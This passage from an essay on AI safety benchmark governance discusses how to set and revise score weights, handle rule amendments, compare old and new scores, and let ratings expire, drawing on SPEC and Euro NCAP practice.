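Any fixed measure becomes outdated, and AI changes quickly. SPEC took nine years to replace its last set of processor tests, and even the three years between Euro NCAP's revisions would be a long time for AI. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has no settled rules for when to revise or retire a safety benchmark. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build such benchmarks, and those in industry said they relied on their own testing, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews are a small sample, but they suggest that a score nobody updates will soon lose its most informed users.

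The evaluator can fix the weights on subjects rather than on individual tests. If privacy has a weight of 1/9, it keeps that weight when the evaluator replaces a privacy test that every model now passes. The evaluator should choose the new test before seeing how any rated model does on it. Replacing tests also limits what a developer gains by training for a particular one.

Another answer is to fix the rule that produces the weights and let the data change. In the earlier hospital example, the weights came from the number of requests of each type multiplied by the cost of one failure.

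| Component | Original requests a month | Original weight | Later requests a month | Later weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about doses | 200 | 40% | 200 | 27% |
| Privacy | 500 | 50% | 1,000 | 67% |
| Harmless requests | 10,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 7% |

Here the number of requests involving private records has doubled, so the weights change without anyone having to argue for it. The harm assigned to each failure stays fixed until the next planned revision, because it is a value judgement and a company could lobby over it. The request counts should come from several deployers or from an audited sample, because otherwise a deployer could change the weights by misreporting its logs.

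A rule like this would also reduce the risk of locking in a mistake, as happened with the assumed share of electric driving for plug-in hybrids. The weight-setter can say in advance what evidence will lead to a correction, for example if real request counts differ from its assumptions by more than half. Developers would then know before training their models that the weights might be corrected, and would find it harder to call a correction a change of rules halfway through, though they might still lobby against it.

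Small amendments between planned revisions are hard to avoid. Euro NCAP issued version 10.1 of its rating rules in July 2026, seven months into a period when the rules were supposed to stay the same. In the post-crash section, at least, the points didn't change, and the main difference there was a new name for one of the guides for rescuers. A weight-setter should list every amendment and rescore all the models if one affects any result.

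For larger changes, readers need to see the old and new scores together. They would need both, for example, if aiXamine raised the weight of privacy from one ninth to 20% and gave each of the other eight services 10%.

| Model | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 80.6 |

A reader who saw only GPT-4o's score with the old weights and GPT-5's score with the new ones would think OpenAI's model had improved by 2.6 points. The improvement is 3.8 points with the old weights and 1.3 with the new ones. Changing the weights takes the evaluator almost no work, because it can recalculate the scores from results it already has.

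Changing the tests takes more work, since the evaluator has to run the new ones on old models, and some of those may no longer be available. SPEC's rules for its 2017 tests, which Oracle's *Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) CPU 2017 benchmark results License* reproduces, forbid comparing results from different major releases. An evaluator could preserve some comparison between old and new results by running both sets of tests on the same models for a few months before dropping the old set.

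Old scores also need an end date. Euro NCAP's ratings last for the rest of the current three-year period and the next two, or six to nine years in all, which suits cars that stay on sale for a long time. Euro NCAP checks every year that a car's hardware and software still match the rating, and can suspend the rating if the carmaker doesn't confirm that they do. Brundage and colleagues want AI audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them no longer holds. Under that rule, a score could expire as soon as the developer changed the model or its safeguards, even if the weights were still current.
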